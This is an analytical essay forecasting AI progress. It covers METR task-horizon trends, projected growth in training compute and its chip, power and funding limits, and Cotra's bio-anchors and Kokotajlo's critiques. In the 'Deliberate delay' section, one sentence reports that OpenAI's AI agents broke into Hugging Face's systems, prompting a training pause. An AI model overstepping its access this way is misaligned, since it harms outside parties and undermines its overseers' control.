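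The table applies this to a starting horizon of 16 hours, the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. For comparison, it also shows the horizon if METR's past trends, which include gains from better algorithms, continued for as long as training compute would take to grow that much at fivefold a year. The table counts a working week as 40 hours.

| Training compute | Algorithms fixed | Trend since 2019 | Trend since 2023 |
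|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times, after 1.4 years | 46 hours, just over a week | 2.5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 100 times, after 2.9 years | 3 weeks | 4 months | 2 years |
| 1,000 times, after 4.3 years | 9 weeks | 2 years | 31 years |

On the trend since 2019, a thousandfold increase in training compute comes with an increase of about 250 times in the length of tasks AI can complete. The increase in compute alone would make that length 23 times greater.

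The last column shows that the trend can't reliably be extrapolated this far. With the 89-day doubling time since 2024, the bottom figure would be about 1,500 years. METR has no tasks that could test any of these numbers, and few people have ever worked alone on one self-contained problem for decades.

The ECI gives a rough check on the elasticity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. A tenfold increase in pretraining adds perhaps 7 to 15 points, which should multiply the horizon by 2.6 to 8. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 is near the bottom of that range, partly because they relied on Llama 3.1, which also gave the lowest ECI gain of the three Llama families. If Llama 3.1 is unusual, their elasticity is probably too low.

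The elasticity also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues calculate how fast effective compute would have had to grow to explain METR's trend, then divide by the growth in training compute. They get about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x. This is close to the usual estimate of 3x for pretraining, though their figure also includes post-training.

### The forecast if compute growth slows

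Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper per operation at the 2018 to 2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would match the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows close to its past trend until about 2028, then more slowly.

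In their projection, AI reaches a 50% horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute had stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon reaches any given length later, so more of the progress happens after the slowdown. If the horizon doubles every 6.5 months and compute growth then halves, each doubling takes 13 months. A milestone two doublings away when growth slowed would arrive 13 months late, and one six doublings away would arrive 39 months late.

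Returns to compute may also fall as runs get larger, as the levelling off among the largest open models suggests. Whitfill and colleagues tried a curve in which γ declines as compute grows, and it fits slightly better (R-squared of 0.972), though a curve with an extra parameter nearly always does. With this curve, a one-week horizon at 50% arrives seven years late instead of two, because each further doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the one before.

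That result already looks too pessimistic. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is little more than one doubling short of a 40-hour week. Extrapolating from Anthropic's version of the ECI, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best available models can do 30- to 40-hour tasks. A seven-year delay would now require progress to almost stop.

Starting the projection from Mythos Preview also shortens the main projected delay. At the long-run rate, its 50% horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 would grow to a working month by early 2028, about when OpenAI's compute growth is expected to slow, so the slowdown would have little effect on that milestone. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. At the same rate, it would reach a month in early 2029, so the slowdown would affect only the last part of that growth. The slowdown would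 have a much larger effect on when AI can complete tasks that take a person a year.

### Where the model fits badly

The acceleration since 2024 is the biggest problem for the model. A doubling time of 89 days instead of 196 means the horizon's growth rate is 2.2 times as high. If growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute, compute growth must have sped up by the same factor. A company whose R&D compute had been growing fivefold a year would have needed about 34-fold growth. Even the 131-day doubling time would require 11-fold growth. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to less than double in 2025, and cheaper chips can't make up a gap that large.

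The same problem appears when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, whose horizon was 61 times as long. With an elasticity of 0.454, that increase requires about 8,600 times as much effective compute. GPT-5's final training run was probably between one and three times the size of GPT-4's, so nearly all of the extra effective compute would have to come from better algorithms. Those algorithms would have needed to improve by roughly 27x to 42x a year, far more than the model's central estimate of 3.5x.

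Post-training is the most likely explanation. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well its base models, which have had no post-training, predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that these figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and had little test text that the models hadn't seen in training. But if it is even roughly right, an elasticity measured by making pretraining runs larger is little help in explaining why horizons grew so fast in those years.

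That elasticity may become more relevant again. Mowshowitz says pretraining has improved since GPT-5.3, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2, but nobody has published a similar test on models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. If the forum guess is right, the largest models of 2026 used about 26 times as much compute as the largest Llama 3.1 model. A small bend in the line at the top of the tested range could become a large error at 1e29 or 1e30 FLOP.

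Another weak premise is that the split of compute between training and experiments stays constant. The paper argues that the simplified formula would also work if each share were roughly proportional to its return. But training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, while the paper's figures give training and experiments about the same return. If OpenAI doubled its experimental compute but kept its training runs the same size, the simplified formula would predict almost twice as much growth in the horizon as the full equation. The gap between the two predictions was probably wider in 2025, because GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's while OpenAI's research compute grew. That makes the fast progress of 2025 even harder to explain with the model.

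The model also assumes that compute is the only bottleneck in finding better algorithms. This assumption excludes a software feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own development without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until such a loop begins.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives reason to doubt that assumption. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI.

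This alone doesn't refute the model, because extra compute for experiments could also speed up algorithmic progress while training compute stays on trend. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A later section covers how far AI research can speed up without more compute.

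If returns fall as compute grows, as they may have done in the open models Llama and Qwen, the projected delays are too short. If returns rise, the delays are too long, and rising returns are one possible explanation for why frontier models' horizons have grown so fast since 2024. The frontier evidence deserves more weight for the next year or two because it comes from the kind of model forecasters care about. But we can't tell from it whether the faster growth would continue if compute growth slowed, because that hasn't happened yet.

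## When the next tenfold, hundredfold and thousandfold increases could arrive

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The trend is less certain for recent models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there are few figures for closed models after early 2025. If the trend held, the next thousandfold increase would take a little over four years. It will probably take longer, because the largest runs have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

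### Why runs, companies and world supply grow at different rates

Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has also risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth in training compute of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured trend.

Training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Instead of training for more than about nine months, a developer would usually do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

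OpenAI provides the clearest evidence of how fast one company's compute grows, because it has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. Their capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew even faster, by about 17 times in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. That total includes inference, the compute used to serve OpenAI's users. Research and development used a larger share than inference in 2024, but the two were about even in 2025, so compute for research and development grew more slowly than the total.

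World supply has grown more slowly still. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5x a year. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of further slowing since 2024 weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Google's supply doesn't seem to be slowing. The computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

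The 2.5x figure covers only new chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing capacity of all chips in use had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. But if sales keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. That already seems to be happening, since a November estimate from Epoch AI has total capacity growing 2.6x in a year.

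| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5x |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | about 4x |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3x |
| All AI chips in use, latest estimate | 2.6x |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x |

### Arrival times at constant growth

The table shows how long each increase would take if growth stayed constant. The dates count from a run of 1e27 FLOP in mid-2026, the forum guess for the largest models of that year.

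| Growth per year | 10 times (1e28 FLOP) | 100 times (1e29 FLOP) | 1,000 times (1e30 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1.4 years, late 2027 | 2.9 years, mid-2029 | 4.3 years, late 2030 |
| 4x | 1.7 years, early 2028 | 3.3 years, late 2029 | 5.0 years, mid-2031 |
| 2.5x | 2.5 years, start of 2029 | 5.0 years, mid-2031 | 7.5 years, start of 2034 |
| 1.5x | 5.7 years, early 2032 | 11.4 years, late 2037 | 17 years, mid-2043 |

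The 4x row applies if the largest runs keep pace with OpenAI's recent growth, and the 2.5x row applies if they grow only as fast as world supply. Growth could fall to about 1.5x if chip factories become the main limit.

At 4x a year, a thousandfold increase over Grok 4 would arrive in mid-2030, a year before a thousandfold increase over the 2026 guess.

### How long leading companies can outgrow the world

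At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the AI compute operating worldwide, and OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20%. Epoch AI thinks even the five developers with the most compute together had less than half. The rest went to things like recommender systems, video generation and less advanced language models.

Leading companies can therefore expand their compute faster than world supply by buying or renting chips that others would have used. Forecasters call this room for growth a "compute overhang". It runs out when the leaders use most of the world's chips, after which their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production.

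In Epoch AI's example, the top two companies start with 20% of world compute and grow fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. Under the newer estimates of world supply, this would happen sooner. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, the companies' share grows by 60% a year and reaches 80% in about three years, in late 2028 or 2029.

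Both companies are already taking chips from other users. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of that year, probably because of the two companies' demand. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power would grow 2.5x a year from 2025, down from 3x before, and its compute would probably still more than triple each year.

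A company can also make its largest run grow faster than its total compute by giving that run a larger share, since final runs have used only about a tenth of research compute. But inference uses the same chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 analysis in which demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that can sell all the tokens its chips can produce loses revenue when it uses those chips for a larger training run instead.

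### Money

Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, so their budgets largely determine how fast supply grows. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that these companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep expanding.

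Once the leaders have used up the overhang, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require chip production to grow just as fast. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold each year, so spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

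A single training run is easier to afford than the cluster it runs on. 80,000 Hours estimates that a run of 2e28 FLOP in about 2028 would cost $6 billion, on a cluster of chips worth $60 billion. A run of 1e30 FLOP is 50 times larger. If a company did this run three years later and chips kept improving at the same rate, it would cost about $90 billion and the cluster about $900 billion.

AI models already bring in over $100 billion a year, enough to pay for the smaller run many times over. Revenue would have to keep growing extremely fast to justify the larger one. 80,000 Hours thinks revenue could reach trillions of dollars within one to three years on current trends. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, but Epoch AI considers that pace almost certainly unsustainable.

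### Power and construction

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined whether power, chip production, data or communication delays between chips would stop the growth of training runs. It concluded that runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and about 200 times the guess for 2026.

An increase in training compute can be feasible without anybody choosing to pay for it. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that companies' compute would soon grow more slowly because investors want to see how well one generation of models sells before they pay for a much larger one. Larger projects also take longer to complete, so investors wait longer for each result.

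| Investment in compute | Main task | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

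On these estimates, each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

Growth has been faster than that so far. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Meta's Hyperion site, planned at over 1.5 GW, was an example in the 2025 argument of a project that would take until late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. This doesn't settle whether the argument is right, because nobody has yet had to wait for the new chip factories that account for the longest delays. Under the argument, training runs could also keep growing fivefold for another year or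 two, as companies gave them a larger share of their compute.

The sites needed for the next tenfold increase already exist or are under construction. The forum guess for 2026 assumed a run on 200,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre by computing power, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Hyperion should have more than 18 times as many as the guess assumed. If a company used all of Hyperion for one three-month run, it could pass a tenfold increase in the first half of 2028. But it would want many of those chips for experiments and inference, so it would probably need several sites.

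The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Known plans imply slower growth of about 2.2x a year from now until January 2028, though companies may have plans that Epoch AI hasn't found. The power use of the largest site has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI. The largest site by power is Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

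Companies could build large training sites more quickly than some people expected, and they can also spread a run over several sites, as Google had already done with its Gemini models. Those people thought limited power would end rapid scaling soon after GPT-5, because no single site could supply enough for the next tenfold increase in compute.

National electricity supply is a more serious limit for the later increases. 80,000 Hours calculates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 even if sales stay at current levels, and that another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40% or more. AI companies could outbid most other users, since electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI models, but they would still have to get the power plants built.

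### Chips and memory

Until recently, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, used most of its advanced production lines for mobile phone chips. The supply of AI chips could therefore grow much faster than total chip production by taking over those lines. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now use about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. If they come to use all of it, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories.

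Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones. Even at full capacity, ASML might make only enough machines for chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, total compute would grow a little over 1.5x a year (1.2 × 1.3). This is the slowest scenario in the table of arrival times.

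The 20% figure is uncertain and based mostly on remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel. It also assumes that large amounts of money would do little to speed up the supply chain. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment over the past five years, so an industry with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for a much larger expansion. Factories would still take years to build, so a few slow years around 2030 are more plausible than growth of 1.5x until the 2040s.

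Each AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory, which sit beside its processor in a single package. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Memory now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

A war over Taiwan could cut chip supply far more sharply than any of these limits. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. 80,000 Hours thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. Companies could keep training on chips they had already installed, but large increases in compute would have to wait for new factories elsewhere.

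### Data

Larger pretraining runs also need more text. A run with a thousand times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B would need about 493 trillion tokens if parameters and tokens grew in proportion. One detailed projection, posted on a forum in 2026, assumes that a leading company has about 200 trillion different tokens to train on, perhaps half from text and the rest from images and other media. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure, and it could be much higher if they use video or the code their customers write.

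A developer that runs short of data can still do larger training runs, but the extra compute is less useful. It can train on the same data several times, use a larger model than would otherwise be ideal, and put more compute into RL, which 80,000 Hours thinks largely solves the data problem.

### A projection to 2031

The same forum projection estimates how much compute a leading company could use for pretraining each year. It assumes three-month runs in which the chips average 40% of their top speed, and derives the number of chips from forecasts of each company's power supply.

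| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Pretraining compute, FLOP | Growth from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 | |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 | 4.6x |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 | 3.3x |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 | 4x |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1e29 | 1.3x |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 | 2.2x |

In the projection, compute grows about fourfold a year until 2029 and then only about 1.7-fold a year. Pretraining compute increases 15-fold in the two years between the 2026 and 2028 models, but only 11-fold in the three years between the 2028 and 2031 models. Growth is especially slow in 2030 because companies keep their newest chips for inference and train on the previous generation.

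The projection reaches 2e29 FLOP about a year after the date in Epoch AI's 2024 study. If growth stayed at 1.7x a year after 2031, a run of 1e30 FLOP, a thousand times the guess for 2026, would come in about 2034. The share effect also points to slower growth from about 2029, so the best guess is probably a tenfold increase in 2028, a hundredfold increase around 2030 and a thousandfold increase in the mid-2030s. A boom in AI revenue could bring the thousandfold increase forward by several years.

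The forum writer also estimated how much better the models would be. Faster chips with more memory would make it practical to serve a 2028 model that has far more parameters but uses only one in 30 of them for each token, instead of one in eight. This would roughly double its effective compute, from 15 to 30 times the 2026 model's, but a shortage of data would cut the gain to perhaps 20 times. The 2031 model wouldn't get another boost from its design and would need 15 times more data than the company had, so its gain over the 2028 model would be about a third smaller in orders of magnitude, or roughly sevenfold.

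If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 7 to 15 ECI points, that growth would add 9 to 20 points between 2026 and 2028, then 6 to 13 over the following three years. The yearly gain from pretraining would fall by more than half.

The forum writer projects an improvement by 2028 about as large as the one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The improvement from 2028 to 2031 would be more like the difference between Mythos 5 and a model halfway between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These comparisons are rough, because Mythos 5 also had newer algorithms and post-training, and because the writer had to guess how much compute each model used. The projection covers only what larger pretraining runs might add. It leaves out further algorithmic advances, so it doesn't predict how good the models of 2031 will be.

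### Deliberate delay

Companies and governments may also choose to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some of its RL training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Delays of a few weeks barely change the arrival times. A year-long halt to training might delay later runs by less than a year if companies kept building data centres and could start with a much larger run when the halt ended. The effects of a limit on construction or chip production would last longer, because companies would need years to replace the missing capacity. 80,000 Hours considers regulation one of the biggest reasons AI progress might be slower than trends suggest, and its forecasts assume no major pause.

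## How a belief about the compute required becomes a date

Nobody knows how much training compute transformative AI needs, so we can't date it just by working out when the next thousandfold increase will arrive. Forecasters handle this in two steps. They first assign probabilities to the amounts of compute that might be enough, which together make up a compute requirement distribution. Then they forecast when developers will have each amount. As a formula:

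chance of transformative AI by year t = F(A × C)

C is the largest training run that a developer can afford in year t, and A is how much more efficient algorithms have become since the forecaster stated the requirement. F(x) is the probability that x FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI. Suppose someone in 2020 gave a 30% chance that 1e31 FLOP would be enough with that year's algorithms. If developers can afford 1e28 FLOP in 2028 and algorithms are by then a thousand times as efficient as in 2020, that forecast implies a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2028.

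### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020, when she worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that many of its numbers were still changing. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2021) that he found it the most informative forecast, with some caveats.

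Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative when run in many copies. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she used it to estimate the compute required. But "training" a brain could mean one person growing up or the whole of evolution. She therefore used six estimates, or anchors, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarises.

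| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network that needs 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome | a brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network that needs 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3e34 | 30% |
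| Long horizon | a brain-sized network that needs 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 1e37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three horizon anchors. For these, Cotra estimated how much computation a brain does each second, then how many parameters a network of that power would have, and used scaling laws to estimate the number of training examples. The compute required also grows with the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience a model needs before it's clear whether a change to it helped. That might be about a second for predicting text, but months for learning to run a business. Moving from the short to the long anchor raises the median compute estimate by five orders of magnitude. Cotra considered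 the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

The other anchors are just as rough. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 1e21 creatures were alive at any time, with an average nervous system like a nematode worm's. The lifetime anchor came to about 1e27 FLOP, which seemed far too low, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural equivalents.

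For the second step, Cotra projected three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

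Together, these assumptions gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### How the forecast has held up

Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

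Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude at 3.6x a year, and less than 12 years at 10.7x. That growth is roughly the distance from the largest runs of 2020 to the middle of Cotra's distribution. John Crox put the newer growth rates into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development. The median moved from 2043 to 2030, with no change to the estimate of what the brain implies about AI.

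Cotra based her algorithm estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't practise directly on a task that no model can do yet. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

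Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) had already criticised how Cotra handled these trends. Her distribution for the compute required gives noticeable probability to everything from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP, a range of 26 orders of magnitude. Yet she used a single number for the growth of each input, so the final dates didn't reflect her uncertainty about those inputs. Barnett thought a forecast that included this uncertainty would be so wide that it would barely narrow down when to expect advanced AI.

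He also expected the dates to move later, because the price of compute had recently been halving every three to four years rather than every 2.5. A commenter replied that more uncertainty also raises the chance of early dates, and that chips designed for AI might improve faster than computers in general. So far they have, since AI chip performance per dollar has recently grown 1.5-fold a year, which halves the price of compute every 1.7 years.

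Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, rejected the anchors themselves. He expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, and argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such change of methods has happened, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did.

The anchors remain mostly untested. If the forum guess of 1e27 FLOP for the largest 2026 runs is right and algorithms have improved 3x to 6x a year since 2020, those runs are equivalent to 7e29 to 5e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well above the lifetime anchor's median but below the other five medians. If compute keeps growing 4x a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rates, effective compute will reach the medium-horizon median of 3e34 between 2028 and 2031.

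METR's results are weaker evidence against Cotra's short-horizon anchor than Alexander suggests. He thinks they rule it out, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and isn't yet transformative. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience the model needs for each lesson during training, so a model that learns from short lessons could still do long tasks.

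### Kokotajlo's twelve extra orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that discussions of timelines should start from Cotra's framework. In a review posted with *Draft report on AI timelines*, he pointed out that it works even for people who think data is the bottleneck. They can put more probability on very large compute requirements and replace the trend in algorithms with one for data collection. When he replaced Cotra's inputs with his own, he got a median of about 2030.

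A critic objected that if the same framework can give 2030 or 2050, people are choosing inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo agreed that this often happens, but said that using the framework had also changed his intuitions. The framework's main use is therefore to show which beliefs a date depends on.

In 2021 Kokotajlo proposed a thought experiment to test one of those beliefs. He asked how likely developers would have been to build transformative AI soon if, in 2020, they had suddenly received 12 OOMs more compute (a trillion times as much) but no new ideas. His own answer was at least 80%, because he thought it very likely that at least one of the several approaches he described, including a simulation of something like evolution, would work. Cotra's answer was in effect 50%, because her distribution had its median at 12 extra OOMs.

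He didn't expect anyone to get 12 more OOMs soon, but he argued that if there is only a 20% chance that the requirement is more than 12 OOMs away, the other 80% has to fall within those 12, and probably some of it within the first few. He calculated that keeping the shape of Cotra's distribution but raising the total within 12 OOMs to 80% would move the median date to the late 2030s.

Reviewers of his argument objected that evidence about whether 12 OOMs would be enough doesn't necessarily bear on whether six would be. For example, a plan for building something with a trillion dollars doesn't show that anyone could build it with a million. The table shows how much this objection matters for someone who starts with the made-up probabilities in the second column and is then persuaded that there is an 80% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough.

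| Extra compute required | Before | Freed probability shared in proportion | All of it moved to 7–12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 OOMs | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 7 to 12 OOMs | 30% | 48% | 60% |
| More than 12 OOMs | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Kokotajlo defended sharing in proportion with an example about a bridge. Suppose you think a new bridge might need anywhere from a hundred to a billion tons of steel, then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You should rule out the largest amounts, but you have no reason to move all their probability to the amounts just below, so the smallest amounts become more likely too.

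One commenter answered with a game of two coin tosses. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is impossible, but the chance of scoring 1 is still 50%, not the 67% you would get by scaling up the remaining chances in proportion. Similarly, transformative AI within six OOMs might depend on some new technique working. Learning that existing methods would succeed with 12 OOMs is no evidence about whether that technique works.

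Kokotajlo replied that existing methods might themselves work with far less than 12 OOMs of additional compute, because his examples were nearly as convincing with 11 or 10. He argued that someone who gives an 80% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough should give at least 50% for nine and perhaps 25% for six. He also thought it was overconfident to put 60% of the probability between seven and 12 OOMs, since that would make 11 OOMs far more likely to be needed than 13. A reviewer disagreed, arguing that if 12 OOMs weren't enough, the approach would probably have a deeper flaw that a little more compute wouldn't fix.

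The commenter with the coin game came to think that the chance for the first six orders of magnitude should rise, but less than proportionally. That seems right, and it would put the figure in the table between 20% and 32%.

The disagreement about the first six OOMs matters much less now, because developers have probably used them. The largest runs have grown by about four OOMs since GPT-3, if the forum guess is right, and better algorithms have added roughly three to five more. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so we can remove the first row of the table and rescale the others. Someone Kokotajlo persuaded now gives a 71% chance that the next six OOMs are enough if they shared the freed probability in proportion, or 75% if they moved it all to seven to 12. Someone he never persuaded gives only 38%. The forecasts now differ mainly because of how likely each person originally thought 12 OOMs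 were to be enough.

### The same belief at different speeds

A simpler way to describe a requirement distribution is to give every tenfold increase in training compute the same chance of being the one that suffices. If that chance is p, then:

chance after n OOMs = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A forecaster who gives each tenfold increase in compute a 20% chance has a cumulative chance of 20% after one increase, 36% after two and 49% after three. With 5% per increase, the cumulative chances are 5%, 10% and 14%. These figures include the effect of the better algorithms that usually arrive while compute grows tenfold.

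The chance per year comes from the same formula, with n set to the number of OOMs added in a year. Growth of 4x a year adds 0.6 OOMs, so a forecaster who gives a 20% chance per OOM should give a yearly chance of 1 − 0.8^0.6, or about 13%.

| Growth in training compute | Time for one OOM | Chance per year at 20% per OOM | Chance per year at 5% per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 1.7 years | 13% | 3% |
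| 2.5x a year | 2.5 years | 8% | 2% |
| 1.5x a year | 5.7 years | 4% | 1% |

Suppose compute grows 4x a year for the next two OOMs and 1.5x a year for the third, roughly what chip supply may allow. Counting from mid-2026, compute grows a hundredfold by late 2029 and a thousandfold by mid-2035. The 20% forecaster gives a 36% chance of transformative AI by late 2029, then adds only 13 percentage points over the next almost six years. Their chance per year falls by more than two-thirds even though their belief about how much compute is needed hasn't changed.

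The slowdown has a much larger effect on the median date of someone who expects less from each OOM.

| Chance per OOM | Median if growth stays at 4x | Median if growth falls to 1.5x after two OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2036 |
| 5% | 2048 | 2095 |

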